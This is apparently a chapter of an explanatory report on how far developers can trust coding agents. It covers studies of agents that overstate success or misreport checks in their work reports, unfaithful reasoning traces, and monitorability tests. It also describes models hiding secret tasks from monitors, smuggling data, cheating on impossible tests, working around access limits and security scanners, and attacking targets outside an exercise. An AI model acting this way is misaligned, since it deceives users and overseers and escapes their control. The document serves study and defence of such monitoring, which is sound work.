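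In an earlier study in the same paper, participants who saw a flowchart of the agent's steps recognised 39% of incorrect answers, while those who saw a list of requirements and assumptions recognised 65%. The tasks differed between the two displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable, but a reasonable sequence of steps can still contain a misread number.

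### Divergence, omission and repair

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared what agents planned, did and reported in 5,851 sessions from an early release of the SWE-chat collection. They reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of actions, each labeled as read, write, execute, network, orchestrate or other, and defined three measures.

Two of the measures use the longest common subsequence (LCS), the largest number of steps that two sequences share in the same order, allowing for other steps in between. Vertical bars stand for the length of a sequence.

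- Divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / |plan|
- Omission = 1 − (number of logged actions that a claim in the report refers to) / |log|
- Repair = LCS(report, plan) / |report| − LCS(report, log) / |report|

Divergence is the share of the plan that the agent didn't carry out in the planned order. Omission is the share of the log that the report leaves out. Repair is positive when the report is more similar to the plan than to the log, and negative when the reverse is true.

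Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it twice and then sends something over the network. It reports that it read the file, changed it and ran the tests.

- Plan: read, write, execute
- Log: read, write, write, network
- Report: read, write, execute

The plan and the log share two steps, read and write, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. Each claim can match at most one logged action. The claims to have read and changed the file match one action each, and the claim to have run the tests matches none, so the report covers two of the four logged actions and omission is 1/2. The report shares all three of its steps with the plan but only two with the log, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3 = +1/3. Repair is positive because the agent reported a test run that it had planned but never carried out.

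In the real sessions, reports mentioned about one action in eleven on average (mean omission was 0.906). Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a report that leaves out many actions is only a weak sign of a problem. Another model predicted from each report which types of action the agent had taken. It scored 0.202 on average, where 1 would be a perfect reconstruction.

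These figures look worse than they are, because both measures mainly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions must have an omission of at least 0.93, however honest and well chosen the claims are. The median omission was 0.949. The reconstruction score has a similar limit, since a list of four correct actions can score no more than about 0.13 against a log of 59.

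Mean divergence was 0.357, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. Divergence did not predict whether the developer later corrected the code, so leaving the plan isn't a fault in itself. Often the agent has learned something along the way. But reading the plan is a poor substitute for reading the work, because more than a quarter of what the reader approved may never have happened.

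Repair was positive in 38.7% of sessions, and its median was zero. It rose with divergence (the rank correlation was 0.548), and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that an agent's report drifts back towards its plan when the agent has departed from that plan. Some of this pattern follows from the formulas alone. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan must also be in the log, so repair can't be positive. More generally, repair can't exceed divergence times |plan| / |report|, a ceiling that rises with divergence. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence of drift than it appears.

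The six types are also too coarse to expose some false claims. One agent reported that all tests had passed when the only commands it had run were text searches of the test files. A search and a test run both count as "execute", so the formula would probably score the claim as a match.

To catch cases like this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules couldn't classify. The model failed validation when they checked it by hand on 99 claims. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder found unsupported, a false-negative rate of 59%, and rejected seven of the 36 that the coder found supported, a false-positive rate of 19%.

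The judge's estimate that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported is therefore unreliable, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusions from it. Because the judge mostly erred in the agent's favour, they regard the figure as a lower bound.

### Four kinds of false claim

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on false claims. The researchers took the episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reports and kept those in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They compared each of 339 claims with the agent's records and sorted the discrepancies into four categories. A claim can belong to more than one.

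| Category | Share | Example | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but the pull request tracked a different branch | Which required results does the evidence establish, and under what conditions? |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line confirming that it had run, then reported "All clean" | What was in the full output? |
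| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without ruling out the others | What excludes the other causes? |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy" after a health check of the old one | Does the evidence belong to this version, file or system? |

In most of these examples, the agent had done real work and could cite a true result, but it claimed more than that result showed. The 225 tests did pass, and the old version was healthy. A developer who takes passing tests as proof would have accepted the first report, although the work had not reached the pull request.

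Agents overstate success in three main ways. Most commonly, they leave part of the work unfinished. One agent updated a form and reported that all the changes were in place, but it had left similar controls elsewhere on the page unchanged. Agents also report success when their code doesn't handle a certain condition. One raised the default limit on a search from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again for the full list, but the page still requested 100. Finally, agents treat a limited check as proof of something broader. One tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

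These shares describe mistakes that a user noticed and the agent admitted. To estimate how common false claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 435 work reports and compared each one with the log up to that point. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those contained two or more. They did not count a claim as false or unsupported merely because nobody had tested it. One researcher made the judgements and another verified them.

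The result is close to Transluce's figure for overstated success, and few of Transluce's cases were severe. Yang and colleagues did not grade severity, but many of the 162 reports may also contain only small errors, such as a wrong count. A developer can expect to find an error in about one report in three, though usually not a severe one.

When users challenged a false claim, resolving it took an average of 4.29 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took very long. The time covers the agent's responses and tool runs but not the gaps before the user's next message, so it doesn't measure the user's effort. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in a random sample from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was probably about software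 that still didn't work, regardless of what the agent had said about it.

Yang and colleagues also built an automatic checker, FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives the complete report and the log up to when the report was written. It picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the log using the four categories as a guide, and returns a verdict with the evidence and its reasons. For the baseline, they gave the same model the same records and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report.

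The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. The main measure, macro-F1, averages a score for recognising false claims and a score for recognising sound ones.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| False claims missed (false-negative rate) | 13.0% | 40.3% |
| Sound claims flagged (false-positive rate) | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Flags that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |

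In one report, an agent described a list as having "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a button to load more. FaithDetector caught this error, which the baseline missed. In another report, FaithDetector flagged a claim that an installation command had created a particular file, because the agent never confirmed that the file existed. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

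The comparison doesn't show which part of the method helped, because FaithDetector had the categories and judged claims one by one, while the baseline answered an open question. The researchers also acknowledge that their annotations may share some errors with the detector.

The published rates imply that about a fifth of the claims in the test were false. If only one in fifty had been false, more than half of the flags would have been wrong. This checker and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's judge are both language models doing similar jobs, but one missed 13% of the bad claims in its test and the other missed 59%. That difference is a reason to test any such checker by hand before relying on it.

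### Omission and falsehood

A report can leave out something important without containing a single false statement. The session in the worked example had the sequence read, write, write, network, and the agent could have described it in several ways:

| Report | Omission | Repair | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, write, execute | 1/2 | +1/3 | Claims a test run that never happened and leaves out the network call |
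| Read, write | 1/2 | 0 | Leaves out the network call |
| Read, write, write, network | 0 | −1/2 | None |

The first two reports have the same omission score, although only one of them is false. A reader looking for false claims has to start from the report and check its claims against the log. Finding a serious omission requires starting from the log and looking for actions that the report should have mentioned.

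An unsupported claim is always a fault, but an omission is a fault only if the missing action would have changed what the reader did next, since any readable report leaves out most of the log. A report can leave out repeated file searches, for instance. But if the network call in the example sent customer data to an outside server, omitting it could do more harm than inventing the test run.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares agents' final messages with their command logs. It flags a run if the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then wrote almost nothing. It flagged Google's Gemini CLI in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, but never flagged most of the other agents and models tested.

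Anyone who trains or scores agents has to watch for both overstated and overcautious reports, because penalising only false claims encourages agents to write less. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported adding a tooltip in seven places when one of them had only the supporting code. The best correction would keep the claim for the other six and say that the seventh was unfinished. Dropping the whole claim would also avoid the error, but the developer would then know less about work that was mostly done. Yang and colleagues suggest giving an evaluator an overstated, an accurate and an overcautious report of the same work, and checking that it scores the accurate one highest.

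An agent's claim of success deserves more suspicion than an admission of failure. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building and improving other agents. In all nine final reports that the record did not support, the agent claimed the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the record.

### Checking a claim of "done"

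The steps below check for both faults. A developer can stop after the first three if a mistake would be easy to fix, but should complete all seven before deploying the work or building on it.

1. Write down what the request required, including any special conditions and where the result had to end up. In the pull-request case, "done" meant that the original pull request contained the merged changes.
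2. Pick out the claims in the report that affect the next decision. A wrong count of files may not matter, but a claim that a security check passed probably does.
3. Find the last edit in the log and the checks that came after it. Read the whole command and its full output, looking for filters, skipped tests and errors that the agent didn't mention.
4. Make sure that the check could have failed. If the agent changed any existing tests, run the original versions on the new code. If it tested against a stand-in, try the real service.
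5. Match the evidence to the right version. Compare the commit that the agent tested with the one about to be merged or deployed, and look at the destination itself to confirm that the work arrived.
6. Go through the log for things the report leaves out. List every file written or deleted, every installation, every push and every web request, and ask whether the user's request covered each one.
7. Treat any claim without a supporting log entry as unknown, and run the missing check. If the agent runs it instead, read the new entry in the log, because a second assurance from the agent is no better supported than the first.

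## What reasoning traces and internal activations reveal

An action log is a good record of what an agent did, but it shows little about why. People look for the reasons in the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought. Researchers who run a model themselves can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs.

### Access, faithfulness and monitorability

Session logs from Codex and Claude Code rarely contain a full reasoning trace. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* that commercial models typically hide the original trace, and that the "thoughts" many agent frameworks record beside each action are much shorter. They therefore studied only open-weight models, whose parameters are public, so anyone can run them and read everything they output.

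Even a complete trace may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what drove the action. Suppose an agent skips a slow test because the user seems impatient, but writes in its trace that the test is unreliable. The stated reason is false, but a reader could still predict from the trace that the agent will skip the test. The trace is therefore monitorable for that purpose, meaning that a person or program can use it to work out that property of the agent's behaviour.

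*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI measures monitorability and cares about faithfulness only where it affects monitoring. A reader can follow a trace that leaves out steps they already know, such as 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication. A monitor therefore doesn't need complete faithfulness, which may be impossible to measure. A monitor can fail because the trace lacks the relevant information or presents it in a form the monitor can't interpret.

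This is a sensible choice for catching misbehaviour, but a developer who is debugging often needs to know the agent's real reason. In the example above, a monitor that looks for skipped tests would catch the skipped test, but a developer who believed the agent's explanation would waste an afternoon repairing a test that worked.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the reasoning in the trace is sound. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial maths problems in which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in the training data, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces had faultless grammar and arithmetic, and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. Models trained on lightly scrambled traces produced no valid traces,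 yet they were about as accurate as models trained on clean ones. These models are tiny compared with the ones in coding agents, and the experiment tests whether a trace is valid, not whether it is faithful. But it shows that writing a trace can help a model reach an answer that the trace doesn't justify.

### Faulty claims and wrong patches

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of what a full trace is worth to someone checking a coding agent. They ran four open-weight models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of realistic programming work, using the small Mini-SWE-Agent harness. The 400 runs produced 212 successes and 188 patches that failed the benchmark's tests. The researchers then looked for false beliefs in the traces:

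1. A language model extracted every claim that somebody could check against the original code, the task description or a library's documentation. It found about 191 per run. The passages containing them made up only 18.5% of the reasoning, and the rest dealt with matters such as planning edits and tracking progress.
2. A separate agent investigated each claim in a fresh copy of the project, without seeing the patch or the test results. It judged 11.2% of the claims false. The researchers checked 896 of those verdicts by hand and agreed with 86.3%, which gives an estimate of 9.6%. They didn't look for false claims that the agent had missed, so the true share is probably higher.
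3. For each failed run, a researcher wrote a correction that made the patch work, then searched the trace for false claims related to the defects.
4. The researchers replayed the run up to the moment before the agent submitted its patch, sent it a message correcting one such claim, and let it revise its work.

They traced 127 of the 188 failed patches (67.6%) to at least one false claim. In one run, an agent had to stop ordinary users of a web forum from creating reserved tags. It considered whether the tags should be case-sensitive and concluded, "Probably exact." But the forum converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so a user could still create the reserved tag "locked" by typing it in capitals.

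The table covers the three main kinds of claim. The error rates are the checking agent's verdicts, before any allowance for its mistakes.

| Subject of the claim | Share of all claims | Judged false | Share of the false claims linked to defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the existing code behaves | 43.9% | 13.5% | 37.9% |
| What the task requires | 31.9% | 5.5% | 33.5% |
| Whether a fix would work | 22.0% | 14.7% | 27.5% |

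Agents misread the requirements less often than they misread the code, but their mistakes about the requirements were more likely to end up in the patch. Only 11.3% of the false claims that the researchers confirmed by hand referred to the wrong function, file or other object, or to one that didn't exist. In most of the others, the agent named the right object but was wrong about what that object did, so a reader who only checks that the names exist will miss most of the errors.

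The replay covered 182 false claims. After the correction, the agent fixed the linked defect in 162 cases (89.0%), usually with a small edit. Only 21 corrections (11.5%) were enough to complete the task, because other defects remained or the benchmark's tests didn't cover the repaired behaviour. Correcting every linked claim in a run at once led to success in 22 of the 188 failed runs.

The replay supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the false claims caused the defects less strongly than it appears to. A message explaining how the forum stores its tags also shows the agent where its patch is wrong, so a capable agent might fix the problem even if the belief in its trace had not caused it. The two newer models made the right repair every time, which fits either explanation. A useful comparison would be to point out defects that had no matching claim in the trace and see how often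 the agent fixed those. The experiment does establish that correcting a mistaken belief just before submission is an easy way to repair a patch.

It is hard to know which of an agent's beliefs to correct. Nearly all of the successful runs (96.7%) also contained false claims, but they succeeded anyway, often because the agent discovered its mistake in time or the patch didn't depend on it. Failed runs averaged about 25 false claims, of which about one was linked to a defect. The newer model in each family completed more tasks than its predecessor but also made more false claims, perhaps because it reasoned about harder details. Counting errors in a trace is therefore a poor way to judge the patch. It makes more sense to start with the patch and check the beliefs it relies on, especially any that the agent qualified with "probably". One agent left a fault in its code after writing that "tests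 won't check", and the tests did not check for it.

In the other 61 failures, the researchers found no false claim directly linked to a defect. One agent wrote a patch file by hand and declared that a block had 77 lines when it had 81. The last lines were lost and the program wouldn't build. Checking the agent's beliefs would not have caught that error.

### Influences the model doesn't mention

An influence that the model never mentions is harder to find than a false claim, which at least appears in the text. Researchers usually test for such influences by adding a hint that favours a particular answer, then checking whether the model acknowledges the hint when it affects the answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), twelve models acknowledged an influential hint in 69.7% of cases overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. When a trace doesn't mention an influence, that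 is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

Tests like this typically put the hint in the user's message, but a coding agent also reads a lot of text through its tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compares the two routes with a test called FACE-Eval. The model gets a contested question, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and material that indicates what the user would prefer. The same text appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It is either a plain summary of the user's outlook or raw evidence, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model has to infer that outlook.

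The main measure is the share of answers that follow the preference without the model stating in its trace that it has decided to tailor the answer:

unstated adoption = *F* × (1 − *V*)

where *F* is the share of answers that follow the preference and *V* is the share of those for which the model states the decision. If half of a model's answers follow the preference and it states the decision in 40% of those, unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

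All 15 models tested stated the decision less often when the preference came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models adopted the preference without saying so 3 to 21 points more often when it came from tool results than from user messages. They also did this more often with raw evidence than with summaries in 28 of 30 comparisons.

Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer, but this didn't reliably help. The gap between how open the models were about influences from tools and from users narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about influences from the user.

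Part of the gap could arise without any difference in faithfulness. Each question has two sides, and 43% to 58% of answers followed the preference, depending on the condition, so some may have matched it by chance. A model that ignored the material has no influence to report, so if models ignore tool results more often, *V* would fall even though they were just as faithful. Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the same model had taken no firm position without the material, which makes chance matches less of a concern but doesn't rule them out.

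FACE-Eval has no coding tasks, and the models didn't choose the tool calls. But if the pattern carries over to coding agents, a trace will be least informative about text from files and web pages, which is where prompt injections come from.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced a set of 13 evaluations. In each, a model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. There are three types:

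- In an intervention test, the testers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the problem has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, the testers can establish some fact about the output independently, such as whether a coding agent cheated to pass its tests, and the monitor has to work it out.

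The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it correctly leaves alone:

g-mean² = (1 − false-negative rate) × (1 − false-positive rate)

A perfect monitor scores 1, one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0 because it gets every negative case wrong. FaithDetector, the checker of work reports described earlier, missed 13.0% of false claims and flagged 2.2% of sound ones, so its score would be 0.870 × 0.978, or about 0.85. The simpler baseline would score about 0.57.

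The score doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, which makes it convenient for comparing models. But a monitor with a high score can still raise mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare.

Intervention tests have to compare many runs with and without the hint, because you can't tell from a single run whether the hint changed the answer. Suppose a model gives answer B in 20% of runs without a hint and in 50% with one. The hint's total effect is 30 percentage points, so it accounts for about 30/50, or 60%, of the B answers in the hinted runs. A good monitor should attribute roughly that share of those answers to the hint.

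With 30 runs in each condition, a hint that does nothing will appear to have a positive effect nearly half the time. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is big enough to count and the remaining 40% to calculate the score. An earlier analysis had suggested that deliberate underperformance became harder to monitor late in a model's training, but this apparent change was due to noise. Under the new method, so few problems showed a real effect at that stage that the researchers would not report a score.

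In almost every setting that OpenAI studied in 2025, a monitor did substantially better with the reasoning trace than with only the actions and final answer. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. A small model that reasoned at length could perform about as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly while being easier to monitor, though it used more computing power.

Asking the model a follow-up question about its conduct also helped, and helped more when the monitor could read both the reply and the reasoning behind it. A developer who asks an agent whether it skipped any checks usually sees only the reply.

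Of the three types of test, outcome-property tests are the most relevant to trusting an agent, because only they can show whether a monitor would catch it doing something wrong. They depend on correct labels. Intervention tests measure whether a model discloses an influence, and process tests measure whether it spells out its steps.

One of OpenAI's outcome-property tests uses coding tasks that should be impossible without cheating. The testers take a reference solution of, say, 1,000 characters, set a limit of 100, and treat any program that passes as a cheat. But the reference solution may be long because it was written to be readable, and a clever agent may find an honest solution that fits the limit. If the monitor then correctly judged that solution honest, its verdict would be scored as an error. An absurdly low limit creates a different problem, because an agent might reasonably take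 it for a typo and openly change it.

Scores for different models are also hard to compare. An intervention test drops the problems on which the hint had no clear effect. Those problems differ from model to model, so two models may be scored on different sets.

### Results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a substantial fall in monitorability from the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested both models using monitors given the reasoning trace alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything. Astra scored lower than Sol for most reasoning lengths when the monitor had the trace alone or everything. It scored higher when the monitor had only the actions and outputs.

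Most of the decline with the trace alone came from shorter traces, some of them nearly empty. The gap narrowed with longer traces but persisted in some tests. The wording of the traces also mattered. When Astra cheated on impossible coding tasks, it often described the trick as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol more openly called it a way around the limit. OpenAI doesn't treat this as proof of deliberate concealment, but Astra's wording would still mislead a person skimming the trace.

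The better score on actions may reflect poor concealment rather than honesty. In one test, both models smuggled confidential figures out in a document. Astra was easier to catch because it put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as image captions and acrostics. In another test, most of the monitor's apparent misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grader about what had happened, so the labels are a problem in practice as well as in theory.

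Models are also getting better at following instructions about the form or content of their reasoning. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), Astra followed such instructions in 60.9%, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

OpenAI then tested whether Astra could use such abilities to escape detection. It gave the model a real coding task and a secret one, such as disabling a monitoring system in a reconstruction of OpenAI's services, and told it to hide the secret task. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that had access only to the trace, but it almost never evaded a specialised monitor that had access to everything and was tuned to miss as little as possible. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, so hard tasks that need a lot of written reasoning should remain easier to monitor. However, Astra can also do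 more than earlier models without writing any reasoning.

These tests measured what the model could do when instructed. OpenAI also reports that Astra respects security limits more often than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. Astra may have received fewer flags because it behaves better or because it is harder to monitor. Better behaviour seems the more likely explanation for the most destructive actions, which monitors can usually recognise without a reasoning trace. For subtler misconduct, the difficulty of monitoring can cancel out the benefit of better behaviour. If an agent misbehaves half as often but the monitor misses twice the share of cases, the number of undetected cases stays the same.

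A reasoning trace may not predict what an agent does next, even when it shows the agent considering the relevant limits. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra frequently considered in its trace what it was allowed to attack, and did so in every run of one subset. It still attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra also often considered that the setting might be simulated, so the rate of such attacks in a real setting could be different.

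### Why training on traces can make them less informative

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the grader can read the reasoning trace and gives a low score whenever the model writes that it will hard-code the answer a test expects. The model can then raise its score either by no longer hard-coding answers or by hard-coding them without writing about it, and training reinforces both. If the model learns to hide the hard-coding, reading the trace will no longer reveal that it is cheating.

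Rewarding good-looking traces carries a similar risk, since a model may learn to produce reassuring phrases regardless of what it does next. In either case, an innocent-looking trace becomes weaker evidence of good conduct, because training has selected for such traces. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI tries to avoid putting strong, direct training pressure of this kind on traces.

OpenAI nevertheless graded some traces by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's account of the error. Redwood, which studies AI safety, saw a draft before publication and persuaded OpenAI to add missing information. Graders could read the traces during part of the training of several recent models. OpenAI discovered this by running a new detection system on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader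 had scored 1.5% of the attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake on a larger scale, exposing traces to graders in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for three of its models.

OpenAI concluded that the error probably did little harm, because graders gave similar scores with and without access to the traces, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. When OpenAI repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, its monitorability score was unaffected. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately applied pressure to traces and found no substantial change in the properties it measured. All but one of those experiments involved more graded traces than the training of any released model.

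Redwood Research mostly agreed, and its reviewer estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models. The remaining worry is about rare statements. If a model mentioned wanting power in one trace in 1,000, and the grader marked down only those traces, then at 1.5% coverage the penalty would fall on about 15 attempts in a million. That is too few to show up in the comparison of graders, but training runs are so large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning power. Its monitorability score wouldn't change, because the rest of its reasoning would be the same.

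The reviewer's rough guess was a 3% chance that the error had trained the models to suppress such statements. Redwood's staff had no major objection to the monitorability metric itself, but they argued that an unchanged score on one set of behaviours is limited evidence about behaviours outside it.

Traces can also become less informative without direct grading. Training that rewards a pleasant final answer can affect the trace too, and a model that learns from an earlier model's output may pick up that model's habits. OpenAI is fairly confident that significant direct grading did not cause Astra's greater control over its traces, and is still looking for the cause. A developer can't detect any of this from a session log, and has to rely on the company to find and disclose such problems.

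### Activations and linear probes

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which make up its internal state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns one of these lists into a score:

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations at a chosen point in the model, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Real lists have thousands of entries, but in a three-entry example where *h* is (2, −1, 3), *w* is (0.5, 1, 0.2) and *b* is −0.3, the score is 1 − 1 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

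To build a probe for false work reports, researchers would collect true and false reports, record the model's activations as it wrote each one, and choose *w* and *b* so that false reports tend to score above zero and true ones below. The probe could then flag a new report even if the trace was empty or misleading.

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be what was intended. If most of the false reports in the collection concerned failed deployments, the probe might learn to recognise deployments rather than false reports. A high score shows only that the model's internal state contains certain information, and the model may not have acted on it. A probe's error rates can also differ on other kinds of work.

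OpenAI says it is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative to reading traces. This research plan gives developers no measurements to justify trusting a coding agent. Useful evidence would be the error rates of probes in detecting the failures that matter in coding, such as cheating on tests, exceeding what the user authorised and misreporting the result.

Using a probe also requires access to the model's activations. The company that runs the model has this access, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. A developer who uses Codex or Claude Code in the usual way receives only text.

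## Automated review of large numbers of sessions

A company whose staff run millions of sessions can't have people read them all, so OpenAI and Anthropic use language models to read the records and pass suspicious ones to human reviewers.

### OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents

OpenAI's coding agents can reach some of the company's internal systems and read the code and documentation of the safeguards around them. In March 2026 the company described a monitor that reviews the agents' sessions. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and received the whole conversation, including the instructions, the reasoning trace and every tool call with its output. It flagged sessions where the agent's conduct seemed to conflict with the user's intent or with company rules. People read only the flagged sessions,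 each of which the monitor had given a category and a severity level.

The monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. One of its developers also gave 30 minutes as the time it took to send the more severe cases to a human reviewer. Either way, the review came after the agent had finished, so it could limit the damage from a bad action but not prevent it. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that the rest came mainly from custom or local setups.

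Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goal. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one session in 10,000, triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. At about seven alerts a day, people could investigate each one.

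The agents' misconduct included working around access restrictions, disguising commands and trying to upload files to the public internet. Some wrote messages meant to redirect the user, much as a prompt injection is meant to redirect an agent. In one case, an agent hit an access error and tried several ways around it before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged the attempted workarounds. Rewriting the instructions made similar incidents rarer but did not eliminate them.

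The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others that nobody had reported. But OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure the false-negative rate on real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI said the test was easier than real work in several respects. The absence of top-severity alerts is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the monitor can detect top-severity cases.

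### Objections to the monitor

In the public discussion that followed, one reader asked why anyone should trust the latest model to monitor itself, since a scheming model could decide not to report its copies. The OpenAI researcher who had announced the system agreed that collusion was a concern and that the company needed to measure it. The researcher still preferred the strongest models as the main monitors for now, and said that several monitors, including some older models, read each session. The misconduct found so far came mostly from an obsession with completing the task or appearing to complete it.

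This is a reasonable answer for that kind of misconduct. A monitor's task is to find broken rules, so a model that fixates on its task has no obvious reason to excuse another agent's shortcuts. The answer is weaker for scheming. Copies of a model can also make the same errors without colluding.

Another reader said employee reports were a low bar and asked how OpenAI had tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The researcher replied that a model would first have to think of such an attack, and that the monitor should catch it planning one because models' reasoning seemed easy to monitor and hard for them to control. The researcher added that testing the monitor with deliberate attacks was still a high priority.

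The second objection seems right. Employees report what they happen to notice, so their reports mostly cover conspicuous cases. A monitor could flag every case they report and still miss most of the subtle ones. The reply to this objection is also weaker now than when it was made, because GPT-6 Astra, released since, has much more control over its reasoning trace than its predecessor.

### Changes since March

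*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside test of the system as it stood on July 21, which found several new vulnerabilities. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that METR estimated 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. For other internal agents that ran on strong models, the estimate was only about 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty. OpenAI's 99.9% figure was for coding traffic, so applying it to all the company's agents would have been too optimistic.

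After a long-running model worked around a security scanner, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and rebuilt its safeguards so that monitors judge whole sessions. Each of the model's steps could look acceptable on its own, even though nobody would have approved the result.

By late October the system had several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews sessions, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. It also lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming. The reader had asked for these kinds of test in March.

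OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the changes. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. If a research model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. A person can also order a halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds. Earlier in the autumn, monitors had detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

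Most of the evidence about how well this works still comes from OpenAI. That may change, because OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, announces that four outside organisations will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When failures are rare, false alarms outnumber correct flags, as in the library-upgrade example. Serious failures can be very rare across a company's sessions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are bad, and that a monitor flags 90% of the bad sessions (its recall) and 0.4% of the good ones (its false-positive rate).

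| | Bad sessions | Acceptable sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 4,000 | about 4,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 995,900 | about 995,910 |
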